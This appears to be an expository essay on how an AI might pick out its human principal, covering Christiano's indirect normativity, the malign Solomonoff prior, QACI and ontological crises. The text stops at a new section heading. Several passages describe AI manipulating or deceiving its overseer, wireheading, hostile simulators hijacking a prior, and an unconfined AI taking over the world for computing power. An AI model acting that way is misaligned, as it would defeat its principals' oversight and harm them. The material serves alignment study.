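# How an AI Could Identify a Particular Human Within Its World Model

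## What it means to point to one person in a world model

Many proposals for safe artificial intelligence have the system serve a particular person by following their instructions, helping with their aims, or at least shutting down when they want it to. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, usually call this person the principal, though some say the user or the operator. The system has to identify which thing in the world is its principal before it can serve that person. This problem is narrower and odder than the question of how the system should treat its principal.

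A machine ordered to "obey Alice" can identify her only through its world model, an internal description of how the world is and how it changes, which it uses to predict and plan. In a chess program, the world model is the position of the pieces and the rules for moving them. A system that runs a factory needs a much bigger one, with variables for temperatures, door locks, camera images and, if it predicts well, the woman who arrives at nine. To obey Alice, the system needs a pointer, which ties the word "Alice" to the right variables. The thing in the world that the pointer selects is its referent.

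### Four questions in one order

The order to obey Alice raises at least four questions:

1. Which system in the world is Alice?
2. Where does that system end and its surroundings begin?
3. Which of its effects are its decisions?
4. What makes some later system the same one?

Philosophers have worked on questions close to all four, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes as only loosely connected, so answering one seldom answers another. One such question is where Alice ends. Some philosophers hold that a person is a biological organism, others that a person is part of one, something like a brain, and others that a person is a bundle of mental states, and no view dominates. Alice's hand is part of her if she is the organism, but not if she is the brain. A world model could track every particle in the room without settling where she ends, because particles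 carry no labels and the line between Alice and everything else is a way of dividing the model. Even a perfect outline of her body would not show which of its movements she intended.

The question of which system is Alice is also easy to confuse with the question of how to check that somebody is Alice. Passwords, badges and face recognition help with checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses fingerprints to explain the difference between evidence of identity and identity itself. A court may rightly convict someone on a fingerprint match, but a person could survive without any fingers, and somebody else could have the same prints. An AI that obeys whoever has Alice's fingerprints would therefore obey anyone else who had them, and would stop obeying Alice if she lost her fingers.

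### Six ways to press a stop button

Suppose Alice supervises the AI that runs the factory. Her console has a stop button, and when the button goes down, a wire carries a signal to the AI. The designer wants the AI to stop exactly when Alice has decided that it should. Every proposal that follows can be tested on the same six variants of this scene, which do not come from any published paper. In each, the button goes down and the AI receives the same voltage.

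- **A.** Alice decides to stop the machinery and presses the button.
- **B.** Alice stumbles and falls onto the button.
- **C.** A robot arm takes hold of Alice's hand and pushes it onto the button.
- **D.** Alice presses the button because the AI has deceived her.
- **E.** Someone other than the original Alice presses it: an impostor, or an exact copy of her with all her memories.
- **F.** Alice presses the button a year later, after the AI has reshaped her views.

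Everybody would count A as Alice's decision. B and C are nearly as easy to classify, since hardly anyone would say that she decided something by falling over. Criminal law treats such movements similarly. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary acts, and neither is any other movement that does not result from the actor's own effort or determination. Similarly, under Australia's federal code, conduct is voluntary only if it comes from the person's own will, according to *4.2 Voluntariness*, an Attorney-General's Department guide for practitioners.

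A machine could not do much with the phrase "comes from the person's own will". Ludwig Wittgenstein expressed the difficulty by asking what remains when we subtract the fact that a man's arm rises from the fact that he raises it. The most common answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out at length, is the causal theory. It says that a movement is an intentional action if mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson, the theory's best-known defender, showed why "in the right way" matters with the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that he could loosen his grip. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Alice could likewise hit the button unintentionally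 if her longing to stop the machine made her hand shake.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Some require the intention to cause the movement directly. Harry Frankfurt required the agent's purpose to guide the movement while it happens. Others ask whether the movement would adapt to different circumstances. If the button were a foot to the left, the Alice who has decided to press it would reach left, while the Alice with the shaking hand would miss. Elizabeth Anscombe and others reject Wittgenstein's subtraction altogether and deny that an action is a movement plus some separable ingredient. If they are right, an AI that searches its world model for a variable called "decision" may be looking for something that does not exist in that form.

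In case D Alice moves her hand on purpose and for a reason, so she clearly makes a decision, but people dispute whether it carries her authority. The nearest well-studied question is whether deception invalidates consent. Lawyers and philosophers mostly say that it does, because a deceived person cannot tell whether what she agrees to fits her values. Lay people mostly disagree, as Sommers found in *Commonsense Consent* (2020). She gave Americans more than two dozen scenarios, on matters including surgery, police searches and contracts, and large majorities thought a person who agreed because of a deliberate lie had still given valid consent. They did not think the same of people who agreed under coercion.

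The kind of lie matters, though, because one movement can fit several descriptions. A man who flips a switch also lights the room and alerts a burglar, and he may have intended the first two without knowing about the third. If the AI tells Alice that the button turns on the lights, she presses the button intentionally but does not intentionally stop the machinery. If the AI shows her a fire that is not there, she does both intentionally, but for a bad reason. Sommers found that lay judgments parallel an old common-law distinction between lies about the nature of an act and lies about something tangential to it, so the false fire is probably the version of D that common sense would accept as her decision. A designer has grounds to be stricter than common sense, because an AI that may treat a deceived press as an order can produce its own orders by deceiving her.

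The impostor in case E is clearly not Alice, however good the disguise, but it is less clear whether the copy is. On the view that a person is an organism, the copy is somebody else. On the more popular view, that a person persists through continuity of memory and character, the copy and the original both have a strong claim to be Alice, so many defenders of the view add a rule against branching or also require some physical continuity. Ordinary opinion may be more permissive than either view. Weaver and Turri's *Personal identity and persisting as many* (2018) reports studies in which people consistently judged that one and the same person was in two places at once. That judgment is of little help to an AI when one Alice presses the button and the other tells it to carry on.

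People might say that the Alice of case F is "not the same person any more". Usually this means that she has changed, which presupposes that she still exists. *One—But Not the Same* makes this point against experiments that treat such remarks as judgments about whether the earlier person still exists, and notes that the answers in those experiments shift with moral considerations. So the Alice of case F is very likely the right woman. Whether her pressing the stop button should carry the same authority as a decision by the Alice of a year ago is a separate question. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that lay people think valid consent requires the capacity to make autonomous decisions, but not that the person used it. By that standard, the reshaped Alice decides for herself, because her faculties are intact. None of these studies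 tested stop buttons, so the verdicts on D, E and F are extrapolations. Friends and books also reshape people's views, and nobody has a sharp line between their influence and what the AI did.

### The tools: causal graphs, information and description length

Formal proposals about Alice draw on a small stock of ideas from probability and computer science, and the factory is enough to introduce them.

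Let D be 1 if Alice decides during a given hour to stop the machinery, and 0 if not. Let S be 1 if she stumbles onto the console, H be 1 if her hand comes down on the button, and B be 1 if the button makes contact. The AI can read B from the wire and may see H and S on camera, but it never observes D. D is a latent variable, meaning one that a model uses to explain its data but that does not appear in the data. Much of what people care about, from health to friendship, is probably latent too.

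A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to those that it directly affects. Here the arrows are D → H, S → H and H → B. The hand comes down if Alice decides or if she stumbles. Suppose that she decides with probability 0.10 and stumbles with probability 0.01, independently. Then

P(H = 1) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.109,

and if the AI sees the hand come down, the probability that Alice decided to stop the machinery is 0.10 / 0.109, or about 0.92.

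In case C, the robot arm pushes the hand down regardless of what Alice thinks. The hand comes down as before, but its movement is no longer evidence about her, so the probability that she has decided stays at 0.10. An action like this, which sets a variable from outside the causal model so that its usual causes no longer matter, is called an intervention. The usual notation is P(D = 1 | H = 1) for the probability of a decision given that one *sees* the hand come down, and P(D = 1 | do(H = 1)) for the probability given that something *makes* it come down. Judea Pearl and James Woodward based accounts of causation itself on interventions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys these accounts. A causal model also determines what would have happened otherwise, as the encyclopedia's *Causal Models* points out. If Alice had not decided to press, her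 hand would have stayed up in case A but still come down in case B. This test does not separate A from D, because the deceived Alice would also have kept her hand up if she had not decided to press.

Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are *conditionally* independent, given a third, if this holds once the third is known. Say that a worn contact makes the button fail one time in twenty, for no reason connected with Alice. B then depends on D, since decisions tend to lead to contacts. But once the AI knows whether the hand came down, the decision is of no further use for predicting the contact:

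P(B | H, D) = P(B | H).

Conversely, an AI that has already seen the hand learns nothing more about Alice's decision from the wire. Conditioning can also create dependence. Decisions and stumbles are independent. But if the hand has come down and the camera shows a stumble, the probability that Alice had decided drops from 0.92 back to 0.10, because the stumble is enough to explain the hand.

Mutual information measures in bits how much one variable tells about another:

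I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. With the numbers above, the uncertainty about Alice's decision comes to 0.47 bits, and her hand carries 0.42 of them. If the robot arm takes over and moves the hand by the toss of a coin, the figure falls to zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so the number alone does not show whether the decision moved the hand or the hand somehow moved the decision, or whether some third thing moved both.

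The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description length, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results. To weigh explanations before any evidence comes in, one can give each program of *n* bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. If two programs reproduce the same log of button presses and one is ten bits longer, the longer one starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight.

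### A description and an individual

None of these tools determines what kind of pointer the designer should want. "Whoever sits at the console" and "Alice" may pick out the same woman for a year and still be very different things to build into a goal.

The philosopher Saul Kripke introduced the term "rigid designator" for a term that picks out the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never picks out anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* uses his example of "Hesperus", an ancient name for Venus as seen in the evening, which is a rigid designator. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also picks out Venus, but only because of how things happen to be. If cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the description might have picked out Mars. What the description picks out can also change over time. When a passing comet outshines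 Venus, the description fits the comet, but "Hesperus" still refers to Venus.

"Whoever sits at the console" can apply to different people at different times, much as the description of the brightest object can apply to different objects. If Alice goes for coffee and Bob takes her chair, it fits Bob. If two people share the bench, it fits both or neither, and at night it fits nobody. A designer who cared more about the job than about Alice would still want this description. When she retires, it will apply to her successor without anyone changing the goal, whereas a pointer to Alice herself would still refer to her.

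Pointers to an individual can go wrong in other ways. Somebody has to attach the pointer, usually with a description or a sample, such as "the woman now in front of the camera". If the camera was facing a poster, the pointer will refer to the poster, and rigidity makes the mistake worse because the pointer will keep referring to it. The pointer also has to keep referring to the same person over time, which is possible only if there is a fact about which later thing is Alice. Some philosophers think that a person is a succession of momentary stages, and on their view there is no single lasting thing for the name to refer to. Even with a rigid pointer, the AI may not know what it has found. Astronomers had to discover that Hesperus was also Phosphorus, the bright object in the morning sky. Similarly, an AI could have one entry in its world model for the woman at the console and another for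 the voice on the telephone without recognizing that both are Alice.

One compromise is to use a description once, to fix the referent, and never again. "The person who sat at the console at noon on 1 March" still refers to Alice after Bob sits there on 2 March. This matters a good deal with a clever AI, which could change how people use names. Kripke pointed out that when we talk about other possible worlds, we use our own names for things, not those used by the people in those worlds. Similarly, if the AI persuades the entire staff to call Bob "Alice", a rigid pointer still refers to Alice, while "whoever the staff call Alice" now refers to Bob.

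### Why a wrong pointer matters

In a weak system, a wrong pointer causes accidents. For example, a cat walks across the console and stops the machinery, so somebody fits a cover. A capable system, however, can make plans that include changing whatever the pointer depends on.

If the goal is to satisfy whoever sits at the console, the AI can satisfy Alice or arrange for someone easier to please to sit there. If the goal refers to signals on the wire, the AI can send the signals itself. Alignment researchers call this wireheading, meaning that the system takes over the channel meant to provide feedback on its performance. Even if the goal correctly and permanently refers to Alice, changing what she wants may be easier for the AI than providing it, which is case F. *The Pointers Problem*, a post on an alignment forum, discusses what it calls compressed pointers, which could let a system aim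 to cooperate with human goals before it has a full description of them. Such a pointer can be short, and the system can fill in the details as it learns. The post also names wireheading and the manipulation of humans as the new difficulties that seem to come with this approach.

The danger remains even if the AI has an excellent model of Alice. It could predict that she would be horrified to find Bob in her chair and still put him there, because its goal refers to whoever is in the chair rather than to Alice.

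## Defining a person as the simplest program that fits a record (2011–2012, revived 2023)

A goal that refers to whoever sits in the chair will refer to Bob once he sits down. A mathematical definition of Alice would still refer to her, because nothing the AI does in the factory can change mathematics. Nobody knows how to write a human mind as a formula, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a formula could pick out a mind by its behavior. In the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?* he later summed up the idea as putting a human in a box and taking "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the crypt.

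### From a record to a person

Suppose that Alice spends a week in a closed room with a screen and a keyboard. A recorder logs what the screen shows her, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ, and what she types in response, y₁, y₂, …, yₜ. Now consider every program that takes inputs like these and returns outputs. Most programs fail to reproduce the log and drop out. Each program *p* that remains keeps its weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. The probability that Alice would type *y* in response to a new input *x* is then

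P(y | x) = [ Σ 2^(−|p|) over programs that fit the log and return y for x ] / [ Σ 2^(−|p|) over all programs that fit the log ].

If only three programs fit the log, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits, their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1. If the 10-bit program returns "stop" for the new input and the other two return "carry on", then by this definition Alice would say "stop" with probability 8/11, or about 0.73.

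Researchers call this weighting the Solomonoff prior. No computer can evaluate the sums exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish, but the sums still define an answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of Christiano's proposal, compares an answer defined this way to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute.

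Paul Christiano used a definition of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines its values, rather than the values themselves. In Christiano's procedure, a hypothetical Alice gets a powerful computer and a very long time to think. Whatever she types goes to the computer, the computer's response becomes her next input, and the formula gives her next reply. Eventually she returns a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the real AI tries to bring about outcomes that score highly.

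The AI could make educated guesses about what Alice would conclude without running this simulation, and improve them by watching real people or asking them. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

One worry is that minds are fragile, so a small mistake in specifying Alice would produce somebody useless or mad. Christiano replied in *What is paul-boxing?* that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong simulation soon makes bad predictions and observations of the real person rule it out. He also thought that the definition of a person should only be a step towards instructions that leave more room for error, such as doing what people want and asking them when the time comes. His reply works well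 for errors that show up in the log, but it does not cover a program that matches Alice for the recorded week and diverges in the third century of her hypothetical reflection.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that decisions about how to model a person contain hidden moral decisions. For example, a model might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable, or include it because the capacity to go hungry may be a source of empathy. This objection is strongest against a brain model that engineers build by hand. In the record-based version, nobody decides whether to include hunger, since the programs have to reproduce any effect it had on Alice's typing. But someone still has to decide whom to put in the room, what to log and how long the hypothetical Alice gets. The essay argues that each of these choices could change the result, and that an AI that optimizes hard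 for a slightly wrong utility function may do things that score very badly under the right one.

### A universe and an address

Four months before publishing this proposal, Christiano (2011) raised a more basic problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*. The shortest program that fits Alice's log may not be a model of Alice. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program could instead simulate all of it and read off what happens in one place.

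Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stand-alone model of Alice's brain takes 1,000,000 bits because it has to list the connections formed by her genes and her life. Suppose also that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe take 10,000 bits, and that an address giving the time and place of Alice's keyboard takes 1,000 bits. The universe program is then 11,000 bits long, which is 989,000 bits shorter than the brain model, so it gets 2^989,000 times the weight. The address would have to grow to 990,000 bits for the two programs to be the same length.

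The universe program can be this short because it contains no list of facts about Alice. It produces her by simulating billions of years, and the weighting ignores running time. Dividing each program's weight by its running time would change little. If the universe program needs 10^120 steps and the brain model needs 10^15, the division would reduce the universe program's 989,000-bit lead by about 349 bits. Truly random events in physics could matter more, because the program would have to include their results. If a million fair coin tosses shaped Alice, recording them would add a million bits and put the universe program behind the brain model.

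A simulation that contains the real Alice also contains the keyboard, the floor and everyone who could get into the room, so the definition has not separated Alice from her surroundings. It may also fail to show how Alice would respond to a new input, which is what Christiano needed it to do. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 address bits describe how to put a new input on Alice's screen. A program without those bits still fits the log, because its universe already contains the screen and everything that appeared there that week. This shorter program gets 2^200 times the weight of the longer one, but it ignores any new input and returns whatever Alice actually typed next.

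### Simulators who want to be found

Anyone who controls the simulated universe also controls the answer. Christiano saw this hazard too, and it became a standard argument about the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* credits him with the argument and develops it at length.

A universe with very simple laws could contain a civilization with enormous computers. Its members might realize that beings elsewhere could define important things by a sum over programs. They could then simulate other universes, find Alice and her log, and copy the log into a conspicuous place in their own universe, adding after the last entry whatever they would like Alice to have said. A program that simulates their universe and reads what is written in that place would then fit the log.

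If the simulators' laws take 9,000 bits and the conspicuous place takes 500, their program has 9,500 bits. The honest universe program has 11,000, so the simulators' program gets 2^1,500 times the weight. It matches the log exactly, so it can't be detected by checking it against the log. The simulators can do this without contacting anyone, as long as they predict that someone will use such a definition and they care about the consequences.

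The argument has weak points. The simulators have to guess which logs matter, and the more logs they copy, the more bits a program needs to specify which one to read. Nobody knows whether such civilizations exist among the short programs, or whether they would do this. A real AI could not compute the sum and would have to approximate it, but this may not avoid the problem, because a capable AI that reasons well about the sum might work out that simulators dominate it and act accordingly.

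It is also unclear how far this counts against Christiano's approach in particular. A commenter on *an argument against indirect normativity* accepted that a remote attacker could take over an AI by blackmail, but replied that any AI that reasons about distant agents in certain ways would face the same danger, whether or not it used indirect normativity. The commenter also thought that nobody could yet describe a system that such agents would have no reason to blackmail. Vanessa Kosoy later built a filter for hostile hypotheses into her scheme for finding a user.

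In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano wrote that later ideas had mostly superseded the box and that it had never really been necessary. He still thought it was important to work out what a person would conclude in a favorable environment.

### A question file and an answer file

In 2023 Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, of the alignment group Orthogonal, published a full mathematical version of question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a proposal that keeps the hypothetical deliberation but drops the model of the person. QACI assumes that the best description of Alice may be a universe plus an address, and is designed to make that address a good one.

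Before anyone launches the AI, Alice receives a long and distinctive computer file *q*, the question. She works for some interval and then saves another file, the answer. The formula locates the question file in a model of the universe, replaces its contents with a different question *q′*, runs the model forward, and reads the resulting answer file. The formula never refers to a person, and Alice is just part of whatever happens between the two files.

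The first replacement question is a text such as "return a good scoring of actions". The hypothetical Alice answers with mathematics that gives each possible action of the AI a score between 0 and 1. Her mathematics can itself use QACI, so she can pass an unfinished problem to another version of the same interval, with her notes as the new question. This gives her the long deliberation that Christiano wanted, spread over repeated versions of the interval.

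In a companion dialogue, Leake explains that the AI takes the mathematical expression, returns one action that it expects to score highly, and halts. The action might be a computer command, which Leake expects would build and launch a better AI. The expression takes no input from the AI, so its true value is fixed in advance and the AI cannot tamper with it.

### How to find a file in a universe

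Leake and Persson call a string of bits on a computer a blob, and the hardest part of their scheme is blob location. Nothing in a universe is labelled as a file, so a location consists of two programs. The first, *f*, splits a complete state of the world, ω, into the blob *b* and everything else, τ. The second, *g*, combines a blob and a remainder into a world state. A rule like *f*, which connects the states of a physical model to the data a designer cares about, is a kind of bridge rule.

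Take a world of only six bits, 100111, with a question file in the middle two. Then *f* returns the blob 01 and the remainder 1011. To ask the question 11 instead, *g* puts 11 into the gap and produces the world 101111. Leake and Persson require this to work for every possible blob *b″* of the same length:

f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ).

This condition excludes some trivial programs. For example, a program that returns 01 regardless of the world would "find" the question everywhere, but it fails when *g* inserts 11 because it still returns 01.

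Many pairs of programs pass the test, so each gets a weight. With their notation slightly condensed, the weight is

K(f, g | ξ) · δ(ω) · average over b′ of [ S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (R(g) + R(f)) ].

K is a simplicity weight, larger for pairs with short descriptions. ξ is information that several locations can share. A description of how to read a particular laptop's memory out of physics might be long, but the formula counts it only once, and each file then adds only a date and a range of memory. The formula doesn't penalize the remainder τ, however large it is. δ(ω) is the weight of the world-state in which *f* finds the file, and it is lower for later states. R counts the computing steps that *f* and *g* take, so slow programs get less weight.

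S measures how much past the real world shares with the altered one. It sums over earlier world-states, and an earlier state contributes more if it was likely to lead to both. Without S, *g* could respond to a request for a new question with an unrelated world that happened to contain it. In a deterministic universe only one history unfolds from the beginning, so a world with different bits in the file would share no past with the real one, and its weight would be zero. Leake and Persson therefore sketch physics as a quantum computer with branching histories, in which one past can lead to both files.

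### Safeguards against the wrong file

The length of the question is itself a safeguard. The string 01 often appears by accident in a six-bit world, but a string of a million random bits almost certainly never does, and a program that constructed it from other data would need about a million extra bits.

But an attacker could copy the question on purpose. Leake's earlier *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledged that its formula might find question-answerers anywhere in the world, including the future, where hostile intelligences could mass-produce them. It proposed favoring locations causally upstream of the AI. The 2023 version does this partly with two large bodies of data about the world, μ₁ and μ₂. Someone collects μ₁ before the question file exists, and μ₂ after it exists but before the AI launches. The formula has to find μ₁, the question and μ₂ in that order, which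 places the question between two known moments.

Also, for each pair of programs, only the world-states with the highest weight count, and in practice these should be the nearest in time. A later copy is therefore excluded if the same pair would find both it and the original. A pair designed to skip the original and find the copy can still get some weight. The weight falls with roughly the square of the elapsed time, so a copy at ten times the elapsed time has a hundredth of the weight, a disadvantage of about 6.6 bits. An attacker could offset that by putting the copy somewhere slightly easier to describe, so the fixed position of μ₂ is probably the stronger protection.

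The answer file needs protection as well, since nobody knows its contents in advance. Here Leake and Persson use a signature:

Sign(π, q′) = ExpensiveHash(π ‖ q′) ‖ π,

where π is the text of the answer and ‖ joins strings end to end. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length that is very hard to predict without doing the calculation. The formula looks only for files that begin with the correct hash of the answer and the question together.

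One reader of the post could see no purpose in this "very unorthodox choice", but it helps catch cases where the formula changes the wrong copy of the question. Suppose Alice's computer keeps a backup of the question, and the formula locates and changes the backup by mistake. Alice still reads the original and uses it to write and sign her answer, so the answer does not carry the signature for *q′*. The signature also rules out stray text that merely looks like an answer. For it to work, the hash has to require too much computation for *f* to compute it itself, or *f* could turn any text into a validly signed answer. Leake and Persson say they may eventually need a more formal way to check for this.

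The final scoring may undo some of this protection. For each location of the question, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the resulting answers to add up to one, so that a correctly located question counts in full even if its answer is hard to find. But the same rule applies to the backup. That branch has no genuine signed answer, so any faint, spurious answers in it would seem to receive the full weight of that location. The scheme then depends on the true question file being easier to locate than its copies.

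### What QACI relies on instead of a boundary

Christiano's definition is meant to pick out a program that models one mind, but the simplest program that fits the record may simulate a whole universe. QACI simulates a universe from the start, so it doesn't have to specify whether Alice's hand, notebook or lunch is part of her. Anything that affects her answer is already in the simulation. Computer files also make better reference points than people, because their contents are exact and one can replace them without defining what a thought is.

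However, QACI needs an interval in which nobody else influences Alice. If Bob reads the question over her shoulder and suggests an answer, the formula still counts the result as the answer. The replacement question could itself lead Alice to involve other people, since she might respond to an unexpected request to score an AI's actions by calling her colleagues, her lawyer or the police, who would then become part of the deliberation. QACI picks out an episode in a certain place, and Alice determines the answer only because the designers arranged for her to be alone there.

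It also needs the correct locations to outweigh all the others combined. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* listed the ways this might fail. The programs that extract the answer could return so much garbage in altered worlds that it outweighs the real signal. Arbitrary details of the program encoding could determine which locations dominate. For the second problem, the sketch suggested having the user compare pairs of actions, so that some of the noise would cancel out. It also capped the scores users could return, so that a false location couldn't sway the total with one enormous number.

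Hostile simulators remain a threat because QACI still sums over possible universes and favors simple ones. Leake conceded in the sketch that its many sums over programs left room for them. Leake generally preferred to counter them with decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and hoped to leave part of the problem to the hypothetical user. That works only if the user already has most of the weight, and Leake admitted that things could go wrong before that point. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average over scoring functions with a bargaining rule that would make threats between them less effective.

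A more obvious criticism is that no machine could evaluate any of this. Leake replies that people already reason about uncomputable questions. To work out what a friend in the room is probably thinking, a person could in principle simulate the universe from its beginning, but in practice they make a reasonable guess. An AI smarter than people should guess better, and it could consult them. When a character in her dialogue worries that the mathematics might describe some alien world, the reply is that pointing to the right world and building a good solver are separate problems, and that one should work on each as if the other were solved. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but a good solver makes a bad pointer more dangerous, because it will find the alien world if the mathematics gives that world the most weight.

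Leake also acknowledges that the designers must confine the AI so well that its only influence is the action it returns. The AI's only goal is a high score for that action, so if it could, it would take over the world to get more computing power for the problem, and kill everyone in the process. QACI defines whom the AI should serve but relies on this confinement to protect that person while the AI works out the answer.

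### Both schemes at the stop button

Under Christiano's definition, the result in the stop-button cases depends on where the recorder is. If it logs the button's electrical contact, Alice's deliberate press in case A, her fall in case B and the robot arm's push in case C all look the same, and a program must reproduce all three to fit the record. A brain model needs extra bits to list the fall and the push as exceptions, but a universe program doesn't, because it already includes the floor and the robot. Accidents in the log therefore favor the universe program, which doesn't distinguish Alice from her surroundings. A recorder on the nerves of her arm would leave out the robot's push and most of the fall, but the designer would then have set part of the boundary between Alice and her surroundings by hand.

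Under QACI, the AI scores actions as a past Alice tells it to, rather than interpreting button presses itself. She could tell it to respect some presses and ignore others, if she can explain the difference. We can test the pointer itself by replacing the button with the signed answer file. A fall onto the keyboard will almost never produce a valid signature, so QACI handles case B well. But a robot arm that forces Alice's fingers to type and sign an answer would produce a valid signature, as would a person who guides her hand.

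In case D, the AI shows Alice a fire that is not there. Under Christiano's definition, the AI can ask what she would do if she saw the factory as it is, provided that the dominant programs respond to new inputs. But the log does not record which inputs were true, so someone else has to ensure that the hypothetical Alice gets an honest description. QACI uses an interval before the AI's launch, so this AI could not have lied to her then, though an earlier machine or a colleague could have.

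In case E, an exact copy of Alice behaves as she does, so the same programs describe both women and Christiano's definition gives no reason to prefer the original. An impostor who arrives after the recording ends does not affect the definition, but one who sat in for Alice on the Wednesday becomes part of the person it defines. Under QACI, whoever answers during the interval has the authority. The order of the files should exclude a copy who turns up later, but it would not exclude an impostor who was at the desk all along.

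Both schemes look strongest on case F, because a finished log and a past interval don't change when the AI reshapes the living Alice. For the same reason, neither accounts for Alice changing her mind for good reasons of her own. If she learns in November that the machinery is poisoning a river and presses the button, the AI must still obey the Alice of last year, who didn't know about the poisoning. That earlier Alice's wishes can override the button unless she told the AI to listen to her later self. If she did, the AI again has to find the living Alice and recognize her decisions.

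## Changing ontologies, and assistance models that take the human as given (2011–2019)

An AI needs a pointer into its current world model to recognize the living Alice, but it may replace that model as it learns. Suppose its first model of the factory has one entry for each staff member, and its goal refers to the entry labelled "Alice". After a year, the AI switches to a model of cells and nerve signals, which predicts the staff's behavior much better but has no entry for any person. The AI still has a goal about Alice, but nothing in the new model shows which of the trillions of cells in it the goal is about.

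Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is the set of things and variables that a model uses. His example is a machine that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to work out how well it is doing.

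A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the AI's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, has this kind of goal, since it maximizes the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. But designers care about the world, and de Blanc objected that a reward signal is only a proxy for it and that the agent may try to manipulate the signal, which is the wireheading problem again.

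### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc instead proposed a method for models with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent acts, the model enters a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's goal is a utility function U, which gives every state of the old model a score.

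The new model has different states, so the method searches for a translation φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. Each new state gets the average score of the old states under that distribution. The method also requires a translation in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which does not have to be an exact inverse.

In a good pair of translations, either model can stand in for the other. To predict what action *x* does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the best translations minimize

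Σₓ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero if they are the same. Here it is summed over the columns of each matrix.

As a test, de Blanc used an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program started from random translations and improved them in small steps, and the best of ten runs gave this result:

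| New cell | Translates into old cell | Score under the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. A goal about the middle of the corridor would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, the new second cell would score 1 and the new third cell 0.503, even though the original goal had no partial scores.

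The translation also loses information, which causes a large error even though the corridors differ by only one cell. An agent that moves right from the new third cell will certainly arrive in the fourth, but the prediction made through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of 0.36, cell 5 a probability of 0.50, and cell 3 most of the rest.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it was intractable for large ontologies. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and he left continuous models and different time steps to others. The method can also lose a pointer to Alice, because he required the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. Suppose the old model describes two operators, Alice and Bob, as behaving identically and looking the same to the sensors. A translation that swaps them scores the same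 as the correct one, and an AI that uses it will serve Bob. More detail in the new model does not help, because the old one distinguished Alice from Bob only by their labels.

People seem to handle changes of ontology better, since they could still identify their relatives after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that this is because everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. People can therefore keep their values when their beliefs about the low level change radically. A pointer to Alice as a whole person might survive a change of physics in the same way, provided that the AI's new model still has a high level with people in it. Later work on latents shared across ontologies covers when that should happen. Demski and Garrabrant do not know what happens to values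 when the high level changes radically.

### Finding diamonds, and finding an observer

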